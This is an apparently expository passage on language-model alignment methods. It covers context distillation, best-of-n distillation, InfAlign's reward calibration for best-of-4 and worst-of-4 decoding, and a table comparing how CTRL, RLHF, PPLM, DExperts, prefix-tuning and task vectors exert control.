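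In context distillation, the model writes training responses with a prompt and is then trained on them without it, so it acquires the prompted behaviour. Inoculation prompting instead includes the prompt during training and removes it afterwards, so the model acquires much less of that behaviour.

A developer can distil a decoding method too. Berdoz and colleagues used responses from alignment-aware decoding as data for further DPO. The tuned model can then generate text in the ordinary way, without the older version running alongside it.

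Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that a single response is about as good as the best of n responses from the original. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give a formula that shows what such a model has to learn. Let C(y) be the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score lower than y. Ignoring ties, best-of-n returns y with probability

n × π₀(y) × C(y)ⁿ⁻¹

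because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. With n = 4, a response that beats 90% of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely as under the base model, and one that beats 50% becomes half as likely.

The best-of-n distribution is also the RLHF target for a reward of log C(y) and a β of 1/(n − 1). Best-of-4, for example, corresponds to a β of 1/3. A developer can reach the same distribution by sampling four responses every time or by training once. If training succeeds, each later response takes a quarter of the computation, but the user can no longer save computation by choosing a smaller n.

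Balashankar and colleagues list best-of-n distillation among the ways of solving RLHF. They usually call best-of-n itself an inference-time procedure, but in one experiment they treat it as "an alignment technique, not inference-time method" to compare its output with that of trained models.

### Training for a particular decoding procedure

InfAlign, first released as a preprint in 2024, keeps the decoding procedure and changes the training to suit it. RLHF normally rewards a model for the quality of single responses, but if the developer plans to use best-of-4, the quality of the best of four responses matters more.

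Suppose one tuned model is steady and always writes a response that beats 70% of the base model's responses. Another is uneven, with half of its responses beating 95% of the base model's and half beating only 30%. The table shows how often each tuned model beats the base model when both use the same procedure. Worst-of-4, which returns the lowest-scoring of four responses, represents an attacker who keeps trying until the model writes something harmful.

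| Tuned model | Single response | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 24% | 99% |
| Uneven | 62.5% | 76% | 77% |

Under best-of-4, the steady model wins only if all four of the base model's responses are worse than its own. Each is worse with probability 0.7, so the steady model wins only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The uneven model nearly always has at least one excellent response among its four. Ordinary RLHF would favour the steady model, which is the better choice for resisting repeated attacks but not for best-of-4.

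Balashankar and colleagues proved that a developer can correct for this without a new kind of training. For any decoding procedure, some transformed reward exists for which the usual RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, gives the best model to use with that procedure. Computing the exact transformation is infeasible for real language models, so they approximated it in three steps:

1. They sampled 100 responses to each training prompt from the base model and replaced each raw reward with the share of those responses that it beat. They called this calibration.
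2. They transformed this share, u, to suit the procedure. For best-of-4 they used e^(10u), and for worst-of-4 they used −e^(−10u).
3. They tuned the model with PPO on the transformed reward.

With e^(10u), moving a response from the 90th percentile to the 100th earns about 150 times as much reward as moving one from the 40th to the 50th, so training concentrates on making excellent responses more likely. The transformation for worst-of-4 instead gives the largest rewards for improvements at the bottom of the range. Moving a response from the lowest rank to the 10th percentile earns about 55 times as much as a 10-point gain near the middle.

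The reported gains in inference-time win rate over the best rival training method were up to 3% for helpfulness with best-of-4, up to 8% for summaries with best-of-4, and up to 5% for harmlessness with worst-of-4. These gains are modest and depend on an automatic judge that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. The argument for matching training to decoding is more convincing than the size of the gains.

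InfAlign is a training-time method by the parameter test, but its benefit depends on how people later use the model. Someone who draws only one response from a model tuned for best-of-4 may get a worse result than from a model trained with ordinary RLHF, as with the uneven model in the example.

### Asking about each property separately

Most of these difficulties come from using one label for several properties that don't always go together. The table separates them for six methods.

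| Method | Does it change the writing model's parameters? | Does the developer train anything else? | When does most of the extra computation happen? | Who can change the setting after release? | Does the effect survive if someone copies only the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | yes | no | before release | anyone who writes the prompt, within the trained codes | yes, but the user still has to set a code |
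| RLHF | yes | a reward model | before release | anyone who can retrain the model | yes |
| PPLM | no | a small classifier, or nothing with a word list | at every token | anyone with access to activations and gradients | no |
| DExperts | no | an expert and an anti-expert | before release and at every token | anyone who can adjust the logits | no |
| Prefix-tuning | no | the prefix | before release | anyone who can load another prefix | no |
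| Training-free task vectors | yes | no | before release | anyone who can edit the weights | yes |

Most of the work in both prefix-tuning and RLHF happens before release, though only RLHF changes the model that generates the text. CTRL also changes the model, but it lets the user choose the attribute, so in that respect it is closer to PPLM than to RLHF.

Whether a method's control is stored in the model's weights matters most for open models. If a company controls toxicity with DExperts and releases only the base model's weights, the people who download them get an unsteered model. The effects of RLHF would remain in the copy, although further fine-tuning could weaken them.

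Saglam and Kalogerias used a similar approach in their 2026 paper on detoxification. In the text, they sort methods into parameter updates, decoding-based control and latent-space steering, but in a table they mark separately whether each of 14 methods needs retraining, gradients at inference, a learned helper or a handwritten prompt. Three methods need retraining, and eight of the other eleven need a learned helper.

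The answers to even these narrower questions can be disputed. Saglam and Kalogerias marked PPLM as needing no learned helper, which is true of the version that uses word lists but not of the version Dathathri and colleagues used for detoxification, which relies on a toxicity classifier. Saglam and Kalogerias gave their own method the same mark, although it relies on a toxicity scorer that others trained, such as Perspective API.

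The two-way division is still useful because it shows practitioners whether a method requires changing the weights. Berdoz and colleagues defend inference-time methods as a flexible option when the weights are "frozen or proprietary". A company that has already tested one version for safety may also have to repeat the tests if it changes the weights. Perin and colleagues give a practical reason for changing the weights, which is that an edited model runs on standard software without a special step at generation, whereas ordinary activation steering has to intervene every time the model runs.
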